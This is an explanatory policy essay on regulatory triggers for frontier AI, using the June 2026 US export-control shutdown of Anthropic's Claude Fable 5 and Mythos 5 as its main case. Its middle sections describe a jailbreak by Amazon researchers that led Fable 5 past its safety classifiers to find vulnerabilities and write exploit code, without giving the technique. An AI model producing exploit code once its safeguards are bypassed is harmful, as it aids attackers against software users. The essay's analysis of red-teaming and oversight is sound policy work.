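# Published evidence thresholds and agency discretion as triggers for regulating frontier AI

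## What a regulatory trigger is

A regulatory trigger is a fact or finding that permits or requires a regulator to act. For example, when a factory's emissions exceed a limit or patients die in a drug trial, a regulator may gain the power, or the duty, to step in. Governments are choosing such triggers for frontier AI, which Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, defines as the most advanced and capable models at a given time. They can publish in advance what evidence will count, or they can let an agency judge each model individually. When a US Commerce Department order of June 2026 led Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline, Axios observed in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that the country had no clear answer to who should make such a decision or what evidence should prompt it.

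### The six parts of a trigger

A trigger has six parts: what it measures, the level that counts, the standard of proof (how probable the fact must be before the decision-maker may act on it), who decides, what action follows, and when that action lapses. The table lists these parts for a speed limit and for one provision of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. That provision concerns models trained using more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

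| Part | A speed limit | The EU compute figure |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The car's speed | Computation used in training |
| The level that counts | Above 50 km/h | Above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Standard of proof | A reading from a calibrated camera | A notice from the developer, with the information needed to show that the model meets the condition |
| Who decides | The police, then a court if the driver objects | The developer notifies; the European Commission rules on any objection |
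| What follows | A fine | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| When the action lapses | Penalty points expire after some years | No fixed date |

The right-hand column follows *Article 51* and *Article 52* of the Act, as published online by the European Commission. The Commission can also put a model in the same class by its own decision. In that case, Article 52 lets the developer ask for a reassessment after at least six months, if it gives new reasons.

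A law can define one part of a trigger precisely and leave another to judgment. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set one of its thresholds at a training cost of $100 million but let the developer "reasonably assess" what the training had cost.

As for who decides, a handful of bodies recur in the American and European cases. In the United States:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls and can tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence.
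- The government's model-testing centre, CAISI until autumn 2026 and now CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), sits in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, though its staff now report to the White House and it has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, under Executive Order 14409, which the president signed in June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
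- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) directs the defence of civilian federal networks, and the NSA's director consults its head on that designation.
- The Treasury has the job of setting up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities under the same order.

In the European Union:

- The European Commission, the Union's executive, classifies models and can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw one.
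- The AI Office, inside the Commission, carries out evaluations.
- A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to a risk.
- The AI Board, which represents the member states, advises the Office before an evaluation.

### Rules, standards and discretion

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards by when their content is decided. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defines a rule as a command whose content the lawmaker supplies beforehand, and a standard as one that gets its content only after people have acted. A 50 km/h limit is a rule. "Drive reasonably" is a standard because it sets a general test, and a court decides afterwards whether driving at 70 on a wet night met it. Open discretion goes further than a standard because it sets no test. If an officer may stop any car he sees fit to stop, the driver has no criterion for challenging the decision.

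Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a legal command is from when its content is decided. A speed rule, for example, can set one limit for every road or different limits by road, vehicle and weather. Some complaints that a compute threshold for AI is too blunt are about its lack of detail, and a more detailed rule might answer them without leaving the decision to someone's judgement.

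Statutes mix these forms. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is a rule. Article 93 contains a standard, "serious and substantiated concern", and the phrase "where necessary and appropriate", which is close to plain discretion. An agency can also start with one form and move to another. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown suggested that once BIS has identified the technical parameters that concern it, it could publish a control so that all developers know where the government's concern begins.

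An evidentiary threshold is a trigger set in advance that specifies what someone must show, how strongly, and to whom. Either a rule or a carefully worded standard can do this. A threshold can be set in advance without being published. Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to set a threshold for cyber capability and keep the benchmarking process classified, so a developer may be subject to a fixed test that it cannot read. The order also does not define the models it covers, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

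### Four kinds of trigger for AI

A screen is an easy-to-apply, measurable test that selects models for closer examination without declaring them dangerous. It usually measures training compute, but a company's revenue or its spending on a model can serve a similar purpose. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on how statutes might define the most advanced systems, says the main advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply to them. The paper's main concern is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As engineers learn to get more out of the same amount of compute, dangerous models can fall below the threshold.

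How many models a law covers depends on where it sets its threshold and how it combines tests. Sexton, relying on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reports that at least 30 models had crossed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, while only a handful had passed the 10²⁶ FLOP that California and New York use. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP *or* matched the performance of a 2024 model of that size, so it would have included newer models that needed less compute. For newly trained models, the final bill required more than 10²⁶ FLOP *and* a cost above 100 million dollars, so more models would have fallen outside it as computing grew cheaper.

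A dangerousness finding is a reasoned conclusion, usually from testing, that a model can cause or enable a specified serious harm. It is much closer to what regulators care about, but it takes more work to reach. Testers can generally measure a capability only after training, and a test score alone is not enough for a finding. For example, Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, in partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. Those scores don't establish whether even the best model is dangerous. Somebody still has to decide what score, on which questions and with which safeguards in place, amounts to serious help for a poisoner, and a published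 threshold for danger would have to include that decision.

A release event occurs when a company makes a model available to customers or the public, and a law can make duties or review begin at that point. Release is easy to observe and comes before most outsiders can misuse the model. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, nonetheless told Axios that regulators should move away from release as the main checkpoint. Companies have strong commercial reasons to launch fast, so any test required before release will probably be rushed. An unreleased model can also leak, or insiders can misuse it. Toner would rather assess the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, such as every quarter.

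An incident trigger is a defined harmful or near-harmful event that creates a duty to report or a power to act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to report incidents. An incident can be firmer evidence than a test result because it has already happened, but if it caused harm, the regulator has missed the chance to prevent that harm.

Another possible trigger, which fits none of these well, is regulators' ignorance of a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers a definition under which a model would count as "frontier" only until regulators understood it. US chemicals law is somewhat similar. It treats a substance as "new" if it is missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's list, and the maker faces controls before production. For AI, regulators would still need a measurable proxy or a set procedure to tell familiar models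 from unfamiliar ones.

### Why an examination needs less evidence than a withdrawal

Withdrawing a product should require stronger evidence than examining it, because an examination takes staff time and causes some delay, while a withdrawal takes the product away from everyone who relies on it. Doctors also match the evidence they require to the action they are considering. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a model from 1980 with two thresholds. Below the "test threshold", the disease is so unlikely that the doctor does nothing. Above the "treatment threshold", the doctor treats without further tests, and in between the doctor investigates. The thresholds depend on the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the examples of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable because it can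 kill quickly, and a suspicious lung lesion, for which they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

The AI Act similarly requires stronger evidence for stronger action, at least in its early steps. Under Article 90, the scientific panel may send the AI Office an alert when it has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk. Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model after such an alert, and the Commission may ask for access to the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission may request measures to reduce the risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern".

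Article 93 sets no test of evidence for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model beyond "where necessary and appropriate", so on the wording alone the harshest measures have a looser trigger than a milder one. A court would probably interpret "necessary" as requiring solid evidence, but a developer cannot tell from the article how much.

Examinations also carry risks, which is a reason to keep some threshold for them too. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

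### The break-even probability

A short calculation shows how the stakes set the evidence that a withdrawal needs. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model available costs society 10 billion dollars, that wrongly withdrawing a safe one costs 0.5 billion, and that a correct decision costs nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Leaving it available then has an expected cost of 10*p* billion, and withdrawing it has an expected cost of 0.5(1 − *p*) billion. The two are equal when

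*p* = 0.5 / (0.5 + 10) ≈ 0.048

so withdrawal pays once the probability of danger exceeds about 4.8 percent. At 10 percent, for instance, leaving the model up costs 1 billion dollars on average and withdrawing it costs 0.45 billion.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, and the answer moves a long way with it:

| Cost of leaving a dangerous model available | Cost of withdrawing a safe one | Break-even probability |
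|---|---|---|
| 100 billion dollars | 0.5 billion | 0.5 percent |
| 10 billion | 0.5 billion | 4.8 percent |
| 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 33 percent |
| 10 billion | 5 billion | 33 percent |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 50 percent |

The method is old. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the doctor's version as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), which with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 0.5 comes to the same 4.8 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces its use for standards of proof at trial to papers by Kaplan (1968) and Cullison (1969), and records that legal theorists have attacked such uses of probability since 1971. Günther (2026) still defends them in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, arguing that judges should minimise the expected harm to justice. The jurist William Blackstone said that ten guilty persons should escape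 rather than one innocent suffer, and many people read this as a threshold of the same kind, 10 / (10 + 1), or 91 percent.

The agency may also be able to test the model before deciding. If the test costs 10 million dollars and always gives the right answer, testing is better than leaving the model alone once *p* passes 0.1 percent, and better than withdrawing it untested until *p* reaches 98 percent. The agency should then test on even a faint suspicion and almost never withdraw a model untested. But slow testing is a reason to act on weaker evidence. If the model stays available during the test, and a tenth of the 10 billion dollar loss would occur in that time, immediate withdrawal becomes the better choice once *p* reaches about 33 percent.

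The calculation takes *p* as given, but *p* is hard to estimate because no agreed method turns a set of test results into "a 5 percent chance that this model is dangerous". It also treats danger as a yes-or-no matter with a fixed amount of harm. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes cases in which probabilities and outcomes are independent from cases in which they are not. AI may well belong to the latter, since a more capable model could be both more likely to do harm and able to do more of it. The calculation also omits who bears each loss and whether a mistake can be reversed. A government can restore a withdrawn model within weeks, but nobody can recall copies of a model once they have spread.

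The threshold also doesn't determine how many mistakes an agency will make. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) shows that convicting at 91 percent certainty need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. Similarly, if 100 AI models each had a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, an agency following the calculation would withdraw all of them. On average, that would avoid 50 billion dollars of harm from five dangerous models and cost 47.5 billion dollars for the 95 safe ones, so the agency would be wrong 95 times for a net gain of 2.5 billion dollars. If bad test results lead to withdrawal, some companies will also test less, and the agency will have less evidence for estimating *p*.

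## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government took a frontier AI model off the market for the first time. It acted three days after the model's release, based on a company's unpublished report of a security flaw, and used an export-control law that has no test for when an AI model is dangerous. American AI policy has rarely, if ever, left so much to the government's discretion.

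### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and patch holes in their own systems. Fable 5 was released to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that checked its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

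Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the US government also approved the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that it did (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Another person close to the company told Politico only that officials had not objected (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). No law required approval, since pre-release review under the president's executive order of 2 June was voluntary.

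The government and Anthropic had already quarrelled over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. The firm named in news reports has denied any link. According to the Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

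Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way to make Fable 5 do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy brought it up on a call about something else, while Politico's source says that Amazon was answering a request for feedback. Herrera and Nolan also report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

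On Friday 12 June senior officials met in the morning and, at around noon, asked to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A person close to the company told Politico that he was on the phone within 75 minutes. Three calls followed with Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others. Amodei argued that a narrow bypass of the safeguards was much less serious than one that removes them altogether. He asked for more time and information and did not promise to withdraw the model.

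Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether the person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by 10 pm. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used the restriction on foreign nationals to get the models shut down entirely. That is an inference, but it fits the officials' earlier demand that Anthropic pull the model altogether.

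### Negotiation and return, 13 June to 1 July

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, the day a group of security experts published an open letter against the order. On Monday the staff met officials and CAISI researchers at the Commerce Department. Wired reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) that the talks ended with the controls still in place. By Thursday 18 June, according to a Politico report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint framework for judging which jailbreaks are dangerous.

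On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an annexed list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first, presumably because the government could choose who used it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government.

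Published accounts differ on several dates and numbers, mostly for simple reasons:

- The shutdown lasted 18 days if one counts to the withdrawal of the controls, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) does, and nineteen if one counts to Fable's return, as the Atlantic Council does. Fortune (2026) rounds it to two weeks.
- Herrera and Nolan put the order four days after the launch, but from 9 to 12 June is three. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* dates that Friday to 13 June, when it was the 12th.
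- Defense One (2026) says the open letter came out on Monday 15 June with 30-plus signatures. Reuters and SC Media say Sunday, which matches the date on the letter itself. Reuters counted more than 80 names and SC Media 126, because people kept signing.
- Mayer Brown places the second Commerce letter one week after the first, although its own dates for them, 12 and 26 June, are two weeks apart.
- Anthropic had 90 minutes to act, but accounts differ on when they began. Spencer Fane treats them as time to comply with the letter. Herrera and Nolan describe a deadline that came before it, and so does a person close to Anthropic who spoke to Politico.

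### What the government had and what it disclosed

The main evidence was Amazon's report. The researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. TechCrunch noted in *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026) that the report was not public. A White House official told Politico that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". The official did not explain what the NSA had checked, or whether it had compared Fable 5 with other models. People familiar with the government's thinking said other companies had also raised concerns, but did not name them.

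Officials may have had a second motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports from one unnamed source that they acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. The suspicion would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, since Amazon's report was about the safeguards on Fable 5 and the public had no access to Mythos 5.

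Very little of this reached Anthropic in writing. Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but he gave no supporting facts, according to Bloomberg's story in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). On the evening of the order, Anthropic said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order.

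Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. It later reported that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself. Its first account, the statement of 12 June, was incomplete because it described the search for vulnerabilities but did not mention any exploit code.

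The open letter supported Anthropic on this point. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, led the signatories, who included security executives from large companies. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the jailbreak allowed only a security review of code, which defenders do all the time. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Katie Moussouris, a signatory who runs Luta Security, had told the Wall Street Journal that such information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. But other security specialists found the letter inconsistent. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, complained that some signatories were playing down capabilities they had earlier described as a threat.

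Officials saw the same finding very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, as saying that the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Wired's sources, the administration still believed after the talks of 15 June that users could get past Fable's guardrails to the stronger capabilities of Mythos.

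Part of this disagreement comes from confusing the harm that the bypass did with what it revealed about the safeguards. If weaker models produce the same output, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents very little of that harm. In the break-even calculation, the harm from leaving the model available should include only the damage that withdrawal would prevent. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument on this point. But a small breach can also be a sign that a larger one is possible, and comparing outputs across models doesn't address that risk. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, which is reassuring but far from conclusive. Anthropic itself expected that somebody would eventually find one.

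According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported their view accurately, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order.

### Whether export controls were a last resort

A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after the administration had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic replied that the administration had neither begged nor asked, and had only given the company a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat.

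Both sides agree that calls took place and that Anthropic did not withdraw the model. If the times given are all Eastern, about four hours passed between Amodei's first call and Lutnick's letter, enough time for both several hours of persuasion and a 90-minute ultimatum. Still, four hours is not long to examine a technical finding, and Amodei asked for more time and information, by the officials' own account.

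The White House told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before Amazon's report, over foreign access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic disputes that the company needed any threat before it cut off the customer involved. If the White House's version is right, officials were already considering export controls when the jailbreak came up, and "last resort" describes only the events of that Friday.

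Several officials and people close to them also cited Anthropic's attitude as a reason for the order. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the crux was the company's "lack of seriousness", and that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem, but a source close to Anthropic denied this to Axios. A regulator can reasonably consider whether a company will repair a fault, because an unrepaired fault is more dangerous. But how cooperative a chief executive is on the telephone is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is, and outsiders cannot tell how much weight officials gave to it. Anthropic's earlier fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, made this harder to judge, though Sacks denied any connection.

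### The legal instrument

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control civilian technology with military uses. BIS administers the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Lawyers call its private licensing letters to single companies "is informed" letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often as a step towards public restrictions.

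Lutnick relied on two provisions in Anthropic's case. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before.

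Neither provision fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities provide some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that ground unprecedented.

#### Is an online service an export?

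A larger difficulty is that no technology obviously leaves the country. When a user in Paris sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the servers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as access to a capability crossing the border without possession of the technology. For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce needed the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule applies only if answering a prompt "releases" the model.

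BIS's past positions suggest that it lacks the power to control remote access to software as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such access under export control, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had the power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 BIS rule did not treat "potential access" to technology as a release.

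Commerce could reply that access to a model allows distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If access allows copying, it starts to look like a transfer. The Harvard essay counters that people can laboriously reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. Rozenshtein suggests another reply, that some *outputs* could be controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool. That theory is more promising for dangerous answers, but Lutnick's order covered all uses of both models, including harmless ones such as help with recipes and tax returns. To defend a ban that broad, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was in dispute.

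The order is probably strongest against foreign employees of Anthropic who handle the weights directly, but Rozenshtein points out that they include some of the researchers the company might need to fix the problem. Writing on 15 June, before the letter was public, he judged the legal framework overall to be at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On remote access, the published arguments favour Bullock, but no court ruling supports either side.

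#### Procedure and the courts

US agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and take comments before it takes effect, and people harmed by a decision can usually ask a court to review whether it was reasonable. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts most export control actions under the 2018 Act from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that provide for public comment and court review. A company challenging an order can mainly claim that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, and generally cannot argue only that the evidence was weak.

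Section 4817, which covers emerging technologies, requires Commerce to follow an interagency and public notice process before it identifies a technology for control. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had done so. In their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard and who would decide on restoring access. Commerce could argue that an interim control has to come before this process to be useful in an emergency, but that argument weakens the longer the control lasts.

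Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the Commerce Department's authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which ended most of what the company wanted the court to stop. An order that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a judge rules on it, so Commerce may be able to use the same legal theory again without having to defend it first.

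### The terms of the settlement

While the controls were in force, nobody outside the government could say what would end them. Sacks wrote that the administration would lift them once Anthropic had fixed the safety issue. Transformer reports that an official quoted by Axios said the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a change of attitude might be enough.

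Lutnick's letter of 30 June rests the withdrawal on an updated BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, in the words that Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes from his announcement. He also cited commitments by Anthropic, which 9to5Mac and Cyber Security News (2026) describe in similar terms. The company agreed to:

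- detect and address security risks in the models proactively, and report them
- work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models
- report any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

None of these commitments sets a level of safety that a model must reach. The most concrete change was a new Anthropic classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. If that is what lowered the risk, the government accepted a fix for one bypass rather than the unbreakable guardrails that some officials had reportedly wanted. But Lutnick did not publish the evaluation, so the cooperation may have mattered as much as the fix.

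It is also unclear how final the settlement is. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick, in his letter of 26 June, had reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change" and to alter the list of approved organisations at any time. Even without such a clause, he could send another letter under the same provisions. The Atlantic Council notes that BIS explains many of its restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but negotiated this agreement privately and left other developers without guidance.

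Anthropic also acknowledged that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It proposed scoring each one by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's discovery would score close to zero on added capability. Officials who believed it gave access to Mythos's full capabilities would have scored it much higher, so even with a shared scale, someone would have had to establish how much capability it added.

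### The six parts of the trigger

The table sets out the order in the same six parts as the speed limit and the EU compute figure.

| Part | In the Fable 5 order | What the government never stated |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | In the letter, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence; in officials' accounts, a bypass of the safeguards and Anthropic's response to it | How the bypass raised the risk of diversion, and how much the company's attitude counted |
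| The level that counts | "Unacceptable risk", from the regulation | How severe a bypass, or how strong a capability, makes the risk unacceptable |
| Standard of proof | None in the letter; an official said the administration felt it had "proof" | How probable the danger had to be, and what the NSA had confirmed |
| Who decides | Lutnick signed, after calls that included Bessent and Cairncross | Who had the final say, and whether CAISI's technical findings had to support the decision |
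| What follows | A licence requirement for all foreign nationals, with civil and criminal penalties; in practice, a shutdown for everyone | Why the order had to reach every country |
| When the action lapses | "Until further notice" | Any expiry date, or any test that Anthropic could meet to end the controls |

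## Review before release under an unpublished US standard

The Fable 5 order took away a model that customers were already using. Since spring 2026, the US government has also reviewed some models before general release. Participation is formally voluntary, and the government has never published the standard it applies.

### Mythos Preview

In the first known case, in spring 2026, the White House refused to let Anthropic give more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. The government had no written procedure for this decision. It had not yet issued the executive order on pre-release review, and it had published no capability threshold above which a company needed its consent.

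Because officials did not give a reason in the form of a rule, other developers could learn little from the refusal. Officials might have objected to what the model could do, to particular organisations on Anthropic's list, or to the number of users. The first objection calls for evidence from test results, the second for background checks, and the third for an estimate of how the risk of a leak grows with each new user.

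### What the order of 2 June provides

President Trump put the review on a formal footing with Executive Order 14409. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build it together with other agencies. In the text that the Federal Register published, the review works as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models and fix the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
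2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development reaches that level.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure, such as power and banking.

Only cyber capability counts. A model that could help somebody grow a dangerous virus, but was poor at hacking, would fall outside the review.

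The order counts the 30 days back from the day the model goes to trusted partners, as the Congressional Research Service correctly reports, though commentators often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on the time between partner access and public launch, so a company could hand over its model for 30 days, give it to trusted partners, and then wait months before launching it publicly.

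The order is also unclear about who classifies an individual model. Under the order, the agencies are to "determine the threshold", and the NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. Read strictly, "such a determination" refers only to the threshold. For classifying a particular model, the order mentions only "the Federal Government". Most readers assume that the director decides both. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, is consulted on the design of the review but is not among those the director must consult.

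Designation leads only to an examination. The order gives nobody the power to block a release, and subsection (c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. That assurance covers only section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws and says that the order creates no right anyone can enforce in court. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the Commerce Department turned to export controls only ten days after the president signed the order. This went against the spirit of a voluntary scheme but did not breach the order's text.

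Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected within a week that the order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability in the courts. One reply is that the programme needs neither because it is voluntary and binds nobody. Whether Heath is right therefore depends on whether a developer can refuse to take part.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

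The administration asked OpenAI to release its new model, GPT-5.6, in stages, and officials approved the first customers one by one. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a restricted period of two weeks, so it began around 25 June. The agencies still had more than a month to finish the framework meant to govern such reviews.

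The working test was whether a model had "Mythos-like" capability, but no public document defined the phrase. A comparison with a known model can be a workable threshold, and the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 used one. But someone has to choose the tests and decide how close a score must come. For a "Mythos-like" test, they must also decide whether to compare the new model with Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, and whether to test it with its safeguards on or off. The choice about safeguards matters because they were the only difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. With these questions unsettled, two careful officials could test GPT-5.6 and reach opposite conclusions.

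De Mooy also points out that nobody had defined when the review period starts, what justifies an extension, or what happens when the period ends. GPT-5.6 was released well within 30 days, so the missing rules did little visible harm, but a developer planning its next launch could not rely on the same treatment.

De Mooy notes that an executive order cannot create a licensing regime by itself, and that the government could not force a company to hand over a model without invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defence. She thinks laboratories probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. The timing supports her view. When the restricted period began, Fable 5 had been offline for almost two weeks and Anthropic did not yet know when it could bring the model back, so OpenAI could see what might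 follow from a dispute with the administration, even without an explicit threat.

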